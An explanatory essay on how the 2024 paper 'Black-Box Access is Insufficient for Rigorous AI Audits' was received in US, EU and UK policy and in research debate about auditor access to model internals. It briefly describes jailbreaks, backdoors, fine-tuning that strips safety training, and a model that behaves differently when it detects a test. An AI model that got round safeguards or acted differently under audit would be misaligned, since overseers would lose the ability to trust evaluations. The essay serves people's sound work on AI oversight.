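# The policy reception of the 2024 paper "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits"

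## What the paper argued and how its influence can be traced

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system, or of how its developer built it, against stated criteria. Several governments have included outside audits in their plans for overseeing AI, but what outside auditors can find depends heavily on what the developer lets them see. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading AI systems had consisted almost entirely of sending a system inputs and reading its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors need much more access than this. Twenty-one researchers posted the paper online in January 2024 and presented it that June in Rio de Janeiro at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

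Stephen Casper of MIT and Carson Ezell of Harvard were the central writers. Most of the other authors worked at universities, but three came from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. Those three had a stake in the paper's conclusion. Apollo Research's short summary of the paper, also titled *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), describes evaluations that look inside a model as a core part of the organisation's vision.

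Taylor Lynn Curtis, then at MIT, contributed mainly to the paper's second section, along with Charlotte Siegmann, Kevin Wei and Andreas Haupt. That section defines the kinds of access, describes how regulation relies on audits, and reviews how audits worked at the time. The contributions statement credits other co-authors with the definitions and the review of practice, so these four probably contributed most to the account of regulation, though the statement does not divide the work that finely. Curtis has a master's degree in technology policy from MIT and, according to Mila's *Taylor Lynn Curtis*, now advises on AI and science policy at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal.

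In discussing regulation, the authors describe two purposes for audits. One is to measure risk, as in the bias audits New York City requires for automated hiring tools. The other is to explain automated decisions to the people they affect, who in some places have a legal right to an explanation. The authors complained that calls for audits often did not specify what access auditors should have.

### The kinds of access

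Four technical terms recur in the argument, and Bucknall and Trager (2023) define them in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes for a particular input. Gradients measure how a small change in the weights would raise or lower a chosen score. Training uses them to improve the model, and an attacker can also compute them for changes to the input. Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main training.

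Casper and colleagues sort access into the categories below. Each of the first four rows includes everything in the rows above it.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Standard test sets, attacks written by hand, attacks carried over from another model, automated search without gradients |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
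| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the internals through an interface, without copying the weights | Attacks that use gradients or alter the internals, study of the model's mechanisms, fine-tuning |
| White-box | The full system, weights included | The ability to copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Review of the developer's methods and data, and tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

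Much of the paper's practical importance lies in the third and fourth rows. On this account, auditors with de facto white-box access can run every test available to auditors who hold the weights, and the only thing they cannot do is take a copy away. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other four kinds, because an auditor can have documents without being able to query the system, or have the weights without the training data or the developer's test results. The grey-box row is the least precise. The paper's definition allows a grey-box auditor to see some activations, but the paper's own table lists only attacks based on output probabilities, as one common example of many possible levels of grey-box access.

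Most of this vocabulary was already in use. The three box colours come from software testing and security, and Akula and Garibay (2021) had applied them to algorithm audits in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*. Their scale has seven phases, from an auditor working through checklists to one who sees almost everything the development team sees. Bucknall and Trager had their own scheme, with a category for training data and other background information. Casper and colleagues introduced two terms, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

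### The argument

Casper and colleagues describe five limits of black-box audits. First, a chatbot accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. These guesses miss rare failures, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), inputs built to make the system fail, and backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off). Second, the auditor cannot study the system's parts separately. If a filter blocks a harmful answer, the auditor does not learn what the model would have done without it. Third, the results depend on the choice of questions, so they can mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it. Fourth, explanations based only on inputs and outputs often get the cause of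 a decision wrong, and a language model's own account of its reasoning tends not to match what it did. Fifth, a black-box test that finds a fault offers little help in fixing it. The developer can train on the failing examples, but such repairs can be shallow. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples, for instance, can almost entirely undo the safety measures in a large language model.

Within weeks, Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits, rejected this list in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also points out that black-box testing lets an auditor apply one standard procedure to many systems, whatever their architecture.

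The argument for white-box access is that it helps auditors with attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning. An attack here is an input designed to make the system fail, and auditors use attacks to find out how badly a system can behave. With white-box access, an attacker can use gradients to see which way to change an input, instead of searching blindly or estimating the gradient from many queries. The advantage is clearest for image classifiers. Text is harder because words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive for attacking language models and that prompts written by hand are among the most effective attacks. But they argue that the methods find different failures, since people write readable prompts while gradient methods produce gibberish that nobody would think to type.

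They add that several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, were developed through white-box attacks on an openly available model and then tried on the closed one. This shows how powerful gradients are, but it also means that a black-box auditor can get some of the same benefit by using an open model. Access to the internals is harder to replace for what the authors call latent space attacks, in which the auditor directly alters the model's internal representations. A model that withstands these attacks offers, in principle, better assurance about its worst behaviour, but the evidence that this assurance carries over to ordinary inputs came from image models.

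Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. The paper illustrates its value with a hypothetical auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can try many conversations and report that no pandering appeared. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier on the model's internal representations to tell whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can tell, the model is probably not tracking the user's politics at all, which is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of conversations without it. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the quality of the classifier. The authors acknowledge that these methods were imperfect and that nobody could yet work out the mechanisms of a leading model in detail, so this part of the argument relied partly on future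 research.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying ability may remain, and a little further training (fine-tuning) can bring it back. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can look for such abilities before anyone else does. This test matters most when outsiders will also be able to fine-tune the model, because the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, or because someone steals and leaks the weights.

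Outside-the-box access helps in less technical ways. Code and training settings can spare an auditor weeks of reconstruction. A description of methods may reveal shortcuts, such as human feedback from an unrepresentative group, and so suggest which biases to look for. The developer's own test results show which tests are still missing. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets had found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that earlier users had overlooked. The paper also argues that a developer who must document its decisions for an auditor may take fewer risks. An appendix extends the category to technical help. It quotes Anthropic, which said after an audit by the evaluation group METR (then called ARC Evals) that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Such help could compromise the auditor's independence,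 and the paper leaves open how a law might require it.

To reduce the risk that this access leaks trade secrets or the model itself, Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. The technical one is an interface that runs the auditor's analyses on the developer's servers, which is what de facto white-box access means in practice. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. Even if the weights stay on the server, certain products of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the parameters, while a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests, and they call the design of such interfaces an open research problem.

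As a physical safeguard, the authors propose that auditors work in a secure room on the developer's premises, an arrangement that some later evaluators came close to. They cite the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. The legal safeguards, taken from financial auditing, are confidentiality clauses, clear terms of engagement, and conflict-of-interest rules enforced by a regulator. With these in place, the authors argue, auditors need pose no greater risk of leaks than the developer's own employees, whom rival companies regularly try to hire. That comparison is reasonable for know-how but less reassuring for the weights of a very dangerous model. The security question was still under discussion in 2026, when RUSI, a British defence think tank, published *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI*.

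The authors conclude that "transparency regarding model access and evaluation methods is necessary to properly interpret" an audit's results, and that white-box and outside-the-box access "allow for substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone". They add that auditors should have more access where more scrutiny is wanted. This position is milder than the title, since it leaves room for black-box audits where the stakes are low. It also fits Bucknall and Trager's finding that basic query access was enough for many evaluations at the time, though perhaps not for evaluations of future models.

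The paper makes its stronger claim in a caveat, where it calls white-box and thorough outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor". An auditor with full access can still lack money, computing power or good tools, or ask questions that are too narrow. A developer who pays for an audit can look for a lenient auditor, and a large company may shape the standards it has to meet.

The authors gave two warnings that explain why they addressed policymakers in early 2024 instead of waiting for better tools. First, norms tend to persist once they are part of regulation, so the black-box audits that developers allowed at the time could become the permanent standard. Second, a weak audit can be worse than none because it gives the public and regulators unwarranted trust in the system.

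### Four grades of evidence

By spring 2026 the Scopus database listed 47 citations of the paper by Casper and colleagues. That count is weak evidence of influence on policy, and even a citation in a policy document may be. Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018) reviewed 86 documents on childhood obesity policy from New South Wales in *Does citation matter?*. Just under half cited research on obesity, mostly to support an argument or a choice of solution, but the researchers could not always tell whether a cited work had influenced anything. Officials may apply a finding directly, absorb it into their general thinking, or cite it to justify a decision they have already made.

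A missing citation does not prove a lack of influence, either. Distel, Grimpe and Poetz (2026), in *From evidence to impact*, studied clinical guidelines for diabetes and found many "token" citations, where a work appears among the references but gets no credit in the text, and many "hidden" ones, where the text credits research without a formal citation. The hidden citations, rather than the token ones, were associated with actual effects on patients and caregivers. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* also notes that policymakers may leave out research that informed them. These studies concern health policy, where citation habits may differ from those in AI policy, but there is no obvious reason to expect AI policy documents to be more careful.

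The evidence for the paper's influence can be sorted into four grades. The strongest is a citation that uses a specific point from the paper and credits it. For example, *Access Denied* (2025), a research paper on auditors' access to data, credits the 2024 paper with a typology of black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access, and with the argument that an audit's effectiveness depends on which of these the auditor has.

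The next kind of evidence is a submission or direct involvement by the authors, such as the comment they sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) alongside the paper. This shows that the argument reached the people drafting a policy, but not whether they acted on it. An author may also contribute ideas that predate the paper. Benjamin Bucknall, for example, had called for research interfaces to closed models in 2023, before he became a co-author.

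Use of the paper's distinctive terms without credit is even weaker evidence of influence. Only "de facto white-box" and the technical sense of "outside-the-box" are distinctive enough to count, and a drafter could have picked up either at second or third hand. A policy document that contrasts black-box with white-box testing may not draw on the paper at all.

The weakest grade of evidence is agreement with the paper. A rule that gives evaluators access to a model's internals may reflect the paper's influence, but its drafters could also have got the idea from earlier work, evaluators' complaints, or their own reasoning.

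Dates can rule out influence. President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*. That was about three months before the preprint, in which Casper and colleagues cite the order as an example of a framework that relies on audits. The paper therefore cannot have shaped the order's text. It could still have affected how agencies carried out the order, which told NIST to develop guidelines for evaluating harmful AI capabilities.

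## Access to AI models in laws, official guidance and lobbying

### United States

NIST asked about access before Casper and colleagues published their paper. Within two months of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, NIST (2023) invited public comments on the tasks the order had given it. One task was to write guidance on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. NIST asked what red-teaming can reveal, given "possible dependencies such as degree of access to AI systems and relevant data". It also asked how developers could share information with outside red teams while protecting intellectual property, privacy and security. In the request, NIST did not distinguish between kinds of access or favour any of them.

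Comments to NIST were due by 2 February 2024, shortly after the paper went online. The authors sent the paper with a comment asking for access, which counts as direct involvement, the second of the four grades of evidence. In its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the think tank IAPS also asked for outside evaluators to have sufficient access, along with independence, expertise and resources. Any later NIST advice along these lines could have come from either comment, or from neither.

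President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This ended the instructions that the authors had tried to influence, less than a year after their comment. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute, which it had set up within NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, advises the president on information policy and dealt with access more directly. In March 2024, two months after the preprint, it published *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, with Goodman (2024) as principal author. The report recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed and invest in tools that give evaluators access.

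According to NTIA, how much access an evaluator needs depends on the question they are trying to answer. In the section *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the agency wrote that access to inputs and outputs may be enough for a researcher to determine whether a system has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes. Citing public comments, it added that an evaluator may need much more access to judge the damage that malicious users could do with an advanced model.

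NTIA and the paper address different questions, though they seem to conflict because the paper uses discrimination as an example of what black-box tests can miss. NTIA was writing about outcomes, which show up in a system's decisions, while Casper and colleagues were worried about the reasoning behind those decisions. A court that only has to decide whether a lender turned down too many applicants from one group may not need to know how the model reached its decisions.

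In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), NTIA also listed documentation, data, code and models among the components that a comprehensive evaluation may require, and added that evaluators may need to know how the developer makes decisions about design, testing and deployment. These are forms of outside-the-box access, though NTIA did not use that term. The agency also warned that researchers may face lawsuits for breaking terms of service, developers may lose trade secrets, and evaluators may see private data such as loan applications. To address developers' security concerns, it pointed to interfaces that mediate between researcher and system, much as Casper and colleagues did.

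Neither of these sections cites the paper. To support the case for deeper access, NTIA drew on comments sent in response to an April 2023 request, notably one from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC argued that auditors should be able to simulate the access a malicious actor would have after stealing the model. It also suggested the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which embeds a team in every major bank, as a precedent for close supervision. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument about stolen weights, but NTIA had already received it from ARC. The overlap therefore counts only as agreement, the weakest grade of evidence, and ARC's comment is a documented alternative source.

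### European Union

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can serve many different tasks, if information from the provider leaves the provider's compliance in doubt or if the model may pose serious risks across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to its source code. This wording allows more than black-box access but doesn't guarantee it in any particular case. The paper is very unlikely to have influenced the wording, because negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, a month before the preprint.

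The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission can enforce them, including by requesting access to models, only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market, enforcement starts a year after that, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

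The Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, contains more detailed provisions on access. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. None of the thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting was an author of the paper, but many others took part. The Commission put the number of participating stakeholders at around 1,000 in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

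The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from November 2024, committed signatories to sufficient testing by independent experts before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) were more specific about access. The final safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, appeared in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025.

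| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model's internals | Providers work towards grey- and white-box access for more evaluators, weighing the security risks | Grey- or white-box access where necessary, case by case, at the lowest sufficient level | Activations, gradients, raw outputs and other technical details, "as appropriate" |
| Background information for evaluators | Information about the model, for external evaluators | Model specifications, training data and past results, as far as best efforts allow | Specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate |
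| External evaluation before release | Only if the provider cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Required, with exceptions for comparatively safe models and for failure to find an assessor | Required, with similar exceptions |
| Outside access after release | "Non-restrictive" access to deployed models | Access through an interface, including to versions without some safeguards | Free access to the most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards |

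In these drafts, "non-restrictive" access described access to models already on the market, not to their internals. A provider could have met it by letting outsiders query its model freely. A separate passage, Measure 10.9, covered internals, and it was weak because signatories would only "commit to working towards" giving more evaluators grey- and white-box access. The change in wording from "non-restrictive" to white-box to "appropriate" access was therefore not a steady retreat.

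The third draft was firmer. Under Measure II.4.11, internal and external evaluation teams were to have the access they needed to evaluate models effectively. This could include fine-tuning, the raw scores behind a model's outputs (logits), the reasoning text it writes before answering (its chain of thought), and a version without safeguards. Where a case required it, teams would also get grey- or white-box access. The drafters defined grey-box access as allowing a partial understanding of a model's inner workings. White-box access meant that the weights, activations and other technical details had to be available for inspection at all times. But the drafters told providers to give the lowest level of access sufficient for rigorous evaluation, and to tighten security as access increased.

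These definitions loosely resemble the paper's. Casper and colleagues include gradients and fine-tuning in white-box access, whereas the drafters listed fine-tuning separately and did not mention gradients in the measure. The drafters also had no separate category for white-box analysis through an interface, though their phrase "technical implementations" of grey- and white-box access could cover it. Neither the measure nor the drafters' note explaining its changes cites the paper. Terms such as "white-box" were in common use well before 2024, so the resemblance again shows agreement but does not show that the paper influenced the drafters.

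Samwald and colleagues dropped the colour-based labels for levels of access from the final provision. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams get adequate access, including, as appropriate, to activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, and to the model version with the fewest safety measures. The addition of gradients brings the provision closer to the paper than the third draft was. The final version also omits the instruction to give the lowest sufficient level of access. But it no longer names the weights, and the access evaluators get depends heavily on how "as appropriate" is interpreted.

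The provider's freedom under those words is limited, because Appendix 3.2 calls for testing a model with techniques at least as strong as those available to the people who might misuse it. If theft of the weights is one of the risks, or if the provider plans to publish them, the relevant attacker could fine-tune the model and compute gradients. Evaluators without such access could hardly match that attacker. This reasoning is close to ARC's 2023 argument, and it gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, grounds to object to black-box tests in such a case. Researchers have since proposed defined access levels that would make the Code's standard easier to apply.

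Under Measure 7.3, a provider's report to the AI Office on each model must also describe the access and other resources given to internal teams and external evaluators. External evaluators may instead send their part directly to the office. This gives the regulator the transparency about access that Casper and colleagues had called for. However, Samwald and colleagues do not credit them for it, and anyone who has had to rely on audit reports might think of such a requirement.

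Access after release remains shallower. Unless the model is comparatively safe, Measure 3.5 gives independent evaluators free use of the most capable public version and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with any chains of thought. It does not list activations or gradients. Providers may grant this access through an interface, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. Working on the provider's premises would be much like using the secure rooms that Casper and colleagues propose, but evaluators would have no guarantee of seeing the model's internals.

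### Industry objections to the Code

The think tank interface, in its *Position Statement*, called independent assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting process. The drafters reported in their notes to the second draft that providers feared an informal pre-approval system and thought there were too few competent evaluators. Other participants wanted mandatory testing.

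The German parliament's lobby register contains two position papers that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to the economics ministry in Berlin (*EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). Microsoft sent its comments on the second draft on 10 February 2025 and those on the third draft on 8 April.

In the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to giving external evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. It argued that this went far beyond existing practice, in which developers chose a few assessors and bound them to strict rules on security and confidentiality. Microsoft preferred outside research, procedures for reporting flaws responsibly, and bug bounties, which pay people who find flaws.

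Microsoft's April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, criticized the passage on model internals in Measure II.4.11. Microsoft wanted the drafters to replace the emphasis on white- or grey-box access with more flexible ways of working with outside experts, such as having them contribute to a developer's internal tests. It also wanted external assessment to be optional, arguing that a recital of the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing. It added that mandatory assessments would use up limited resources for uncertain benefit, because the science of evaluation was young, qualified assessors were few, and there was no settled way to tell whether an external test was valid.

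The shortage of good evaluators was a fair point, and the drafters had already responded to it with a grace period until November 2025. It is a reason not to make external assessment compulsory immediately. It is a weaker argument against giving qualified evaluators deep access, since restricting their access does not increase their number. Bug bounties are good for finding particular faults in a released product, but most participants work with black-box access, which is the situation the paper criticises.

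Microsoft's first objection matched a change in the text. In the third draft, the drafters explained that stakeholders had been concerned about the phrase "non-restrictive access to deployed models", and clarified that access through an interface was enough. This is good evidence that stakeholders' objections led to the change, but there is no such evidence for Microsoft's objection in particular. The drafters named no company in their note, and they had received 336 responses to the second draft, according to the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

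It is harder to explain why the drafters removed the terms "grey-box" and "white-box" from the access provision after April, because the final Code has no notes on what changed or why. Microsoft had asked for less emphasis on the terms, but the drafters did not make the substantive changes it wanted. They kept external evaluation as the default and listed specific internals for evaluators to see. They may have removed the terms because a list is clearer than two loosely defined labels.

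The wider lobbying campaign is better documented than its effects. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, reported that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the Code and had structural advantages early in the process, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The paper by Casper and colleagues cites an earlier example of such resistance, Google's 2021 lobbying over access to source code.

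The think tank Pour Demain published a policy brief on how evaluators should test models under the Code. According to the summary in OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations*, Pour Demain called black-box testing insufficient and recommended combining it with "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box" methods. Both terms are the paper's own, and the criticism of black-box testing restates its title. The brief very probably drew on the paper, directly or at second hand, which makes it the best evidence that the argument reached the debate over the Code. It does not show that the drafters accepted the argument, and neither term appears in the access provisions of the third draft or the final Code.

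### United Kingdom

To support its case, Pour Demain's brief cited OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data and models without copying them. OpenMined had been working with the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and the brief presented this work as one technical means of evaluating models securely. Such software could make de facto white-box access practical. OpenMined refers to the institute by the name it had until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute, so the brief probably came out before the Code's third draft.

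In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the defence think tank RUSI recommends that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical evaluations. It also wants developers, evaluators and policymakers to share one set of access levels: black-box, grey-box and white-box. The EU's drafters had tried these labels in the access provision and then removed them. RUSI's recommendation supports the 2024 paper's complaint that policymakers leave access undefined, but the labels are too common to show where RUSI got them. RUSI's advice also does not commit the British government to act.

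## Criticism and refinement in the research literature

### O'Neil's case for black-box audits

In a mathbabe post of 15 February 2024, Cathy O'Neil questioned whether auditors needed more access than they already had. She had read the paper hoping to learn what deeper access could add to her own company's audits, but concluded that academics had misjudged work that mostly happens outside academia. She responded to each of the five limits of black-box access that the paper describes.

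Casper and colleagues had written that black-box auditors must guess which inputs matter. O'Neil replied that she doesn't need to guess, because she doesn't invent inputs. She collects all the historical data she can get, from the company or through a regulator, and looks at how the system treated real people. This is a good answer for a hiring or credit system. New York City's rules for bias audits of hiring tools follow the same approach, as Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur describe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Auditors must use historical data, and may use test data, such as invented applications, only when the historical data are too sparse for a statistically significant result. Even a large set of records can be too sparse, because auditors are not allowed to infer an applicant's missing race or sex. If the employer never collected this information, they may have to invent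 applicants.

An unreleased general-purpose model has no such records because nobody outside the company has used it. The auditor therefore has to choose the inputs, and the paper's objection still applies. Records from an older model help only partly, since the new model may do things the old one could not.

O'Neil's records also go beyond black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, because data on how a company has used its system are closer to outside-the-box access. Her audits therefore rely on some of the extra access the paper recommends, even though she never looks inside the model.

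Her second reply was that an auditor should establish whether something is going wrong and leave others to find out where. On this view, if a healthcare algorithm treats Black patients badly, the audit only needs to show that it does. This approach suits a system that is already making decisions, but it works less well when the harm depends on a safeguard failing. If a filter blocks a model's instructions for making a weapon, the auditor still needs to know whether the model can write them, in case someone gets round the filter. Testing the model and the filter separately can reveal this danger.

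On misleading results, O'Neil said that an auditor need not care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests. A reader objected under the post that this was box-ticking that left the underlying problem in place, which could end in catastrophe where the stakes are high. A reply in the thread said that every system needs constant monitoring, however well people think they understand it. Monitoring is a reasonable safeguard for a lender, who can notice a growing gap between groups and correct it, but it is much less reassuring if the first failure it catches is a major cyberattack.

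O'Neil agreed that black-box explanations are unreliable, but she considered almost all explanations of algorithms nonsense and preferred to test for harm. Where the law entitles people to an explanation, testing for harm doesn't provide one. A test on thousands of loan applications can show that a lender treats one group unfairly, but not why it turned down a particular applicant. Deeper access might not produce a trustworthy explanation either, because the methods were immature in 2024.

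Finally, O'Neil accepted that black-box audits offer little help with repairs, but said that they shouldn't offer it, because an auditor who also earns money from fixing problems has an incentive to find problems, or to find only fixable ones. Financial auditing supports her concern. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was auditing work it had helped design. But they also point to security testing, where testers attack a company's systems and then help the company fix the faults. An auditor who explains the cause of a fault without selling the repair avoids most of the conflict that worried O'Neil.

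### Rare failures and random testing

A hypothetical example shows why the purpose of an audit matters so much. Suppose one input in a million makes a model fail badly, and an auditor tests 10,000 inputs chosen at random. The chance that the auditor finds no failures is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%.

After 10,000 random inputs with no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000. If the failure rate were p, the chance of that many clean answers in a row would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. That limit is 300 times the true rate of one in a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once, the auditor would need about three million random inputs. A service that handled 100 million similar requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

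The same number of records is much more informative in a discrimination audit. If a hiring tool has screened 5,000 applicants from each of two groups and selected around 30% of them, a difference of two percentage points between the groups' selection rates is statistically significant.

But the calculation applies only to random inputs, and competent testers rarely search at random. They try known jailbreaks, vary whatever nearly worked, and concentrate on dangerous subjects. Cen and Alur note that choosing each query based on earlier answers makes an audit more likely to catch a violation at the same rate of false alarms. A white-box auditor can also use gradients to guide the search. The example does not show how much faster either method would find the failure, and a trigger that works like an arbitrary password could make both ineffective. A targeted search that finds nothing also cannot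 establish an upper limit on the failure rate, such as 3 in 10,000, because its inputs are not a random sample.

### When an auditor needs more than black-box access

After Casper and colleagues described the limits of black-box access, Cen and Alur asked in October 2024 what minimum access an auditor needs. They compared access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model. Only access to the finished model shows how the system will behave, because the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. They concluded that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. This implies that outside-the-box access, such as access to a developer's documents, cannot replace testing the model.

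Cen and Alur see other merits in black-box access. It exposes few trade secrets, lets auditors try situations that haven't yet come up, and works better for AI than for people. To test a company's human recruiters this way, an auditor would have to ask all of them to judge the same applications, and the recruiters could hide their usual preferences. Cen and Alur write that a model's answers are guaranteed to be faithful to how it behaves in practice. This claim is too strong, because a developer could supply a different version for the audit, or the model could behave differently when it detects a test. Cen and Alur themselves list matching audit evidence to the deployed system as a remaining concern.

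They also give an example of what queries can miss. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula might have asked the company to justify it years earlier.

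Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide when auditors need more than black-box access. They write a legal requirement as a quantity g(f), calculated for a system f, that must not exceed zero. For a rule against discrimination, g(f) could be the gap between two groups' selection rates minus the largest gap allowed. For a rule against severe harm, it could be the harm done by the system's worst output minus the maximum allowed.

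The auditor then needs a presumption about whether the system complies with the law. If the law presumes compliance, the auditor has to prove a violation and the company benefits from releasing as little data as possible, whereas a presumption of violation gives the company a reason to release more, because only evidence can clear it. New York's rules call for statistically significant audits without settling which presumption applies. This is a flaw because a significance test can reject a presumption but never confirm it, so an auditor who correctly presumes that a system is fair has no significant result to report.

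Statistical methods can determine what evidence an auditor needs once the presumption, the tolerated error rate and the assumptions about the data are fixed. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access under New York's law, since the law concerns selection rates. They think audits of privacy, or of whether a model has "unlearned" certain data, may need more.

Their two kinds of rule also help explain the dispute between O'Neil and Casper and colleagues. O'Neil mostly audits averages such as selection rates, which auditors can estimate well from a modest sample, whereas much of the 2024 paper is about a system's worst output, which even a large sample can miss.

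Cen and Alur cite the paper for the narrower point that grey-box and white-box methods may reveal more about how to correct a fault. They agree that black-box access is not always enough, and add that it does not reveal a developer's intentions, which often matter in US law. But they consider access to the whole training process unnecessary in many cases, because an audit that must work for many systems can't depend on the details of each one.

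### Access without accountability

Another line of criticism concerns what happens after an audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane et al., 2024), published in January 2024, the same month as the preprint, called audits an "aspirational accountability measure". *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises that work as saying that auditors should be clear about why they are assessing a system, what the assessment is meant to achieve and how to do it. Audits outside academia have often had serious consequences, such as the UK Information Commissioner's Office fining TikTok for misusing children's data. But audits can also reinforce existing inequalities of power, and companies can use them to look accountable without being so, a practice known as audit-washing.

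The TikTok fine depended on a regulator's legal powers. Auditors who have a model's weights but no legal powers behind them can only report what they find, and perhaps not even that if their contract forbids publication. Casper and colleagues had allowed for this by calling deep access necessary but not sufficient. Deeper access could also increase the risk of audit-washing by making a weak audit more persuasive. A company could advertise that its auditors had seen everything, even if it had chosen their questions and given them only a week.

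### Proposals that build on the paper

Four later papers turned the argument into more detailed proposals, and Casper and Bucknall contributed to all of them. Both co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Casper also co-wrote the 2026 paper on access levels discussed below, on which Bucknall commented, and both commented on the other two. These papers show researchers who knew one another developing an idea together, which is weaker evidence of influence than adoption by strangers. The total of 47 citations in Scopus does not distinguish between the two. Cen and Alur's citation is stronger evidence of influence, since they thank none of the 2024 paper's authors.

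Paskov, Berglund and colleagues wrote *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper published by the research organisation RAND in November 2024, partly for the people drafting the EU's Code of Practice. They proposed a body of independent experts to set and update standards for evaluating general-purpose models, and listed commitments that providers could make. One was white-box access, for which they cited "Black-Box Access is Insufficient". Others covered fine-tuning through an interface, model versions without safety measures, separate access to components such as moderation filters, and training data or descriptions of it. The new body would decide how much access was sufficient, in proportion to the risk. The final Code instead calls for various kinds of access "as appropriate", with the provider making the initial judgement.

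Paskov and colleagues suggested the same kinds of safeguards for trade secrets as the 2024 paper did. They also used its phrase "de facto white-box", but beside it they cited Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper on structured access. A policymaker who borrowed the phrase from them could easily have credited the wrong source.

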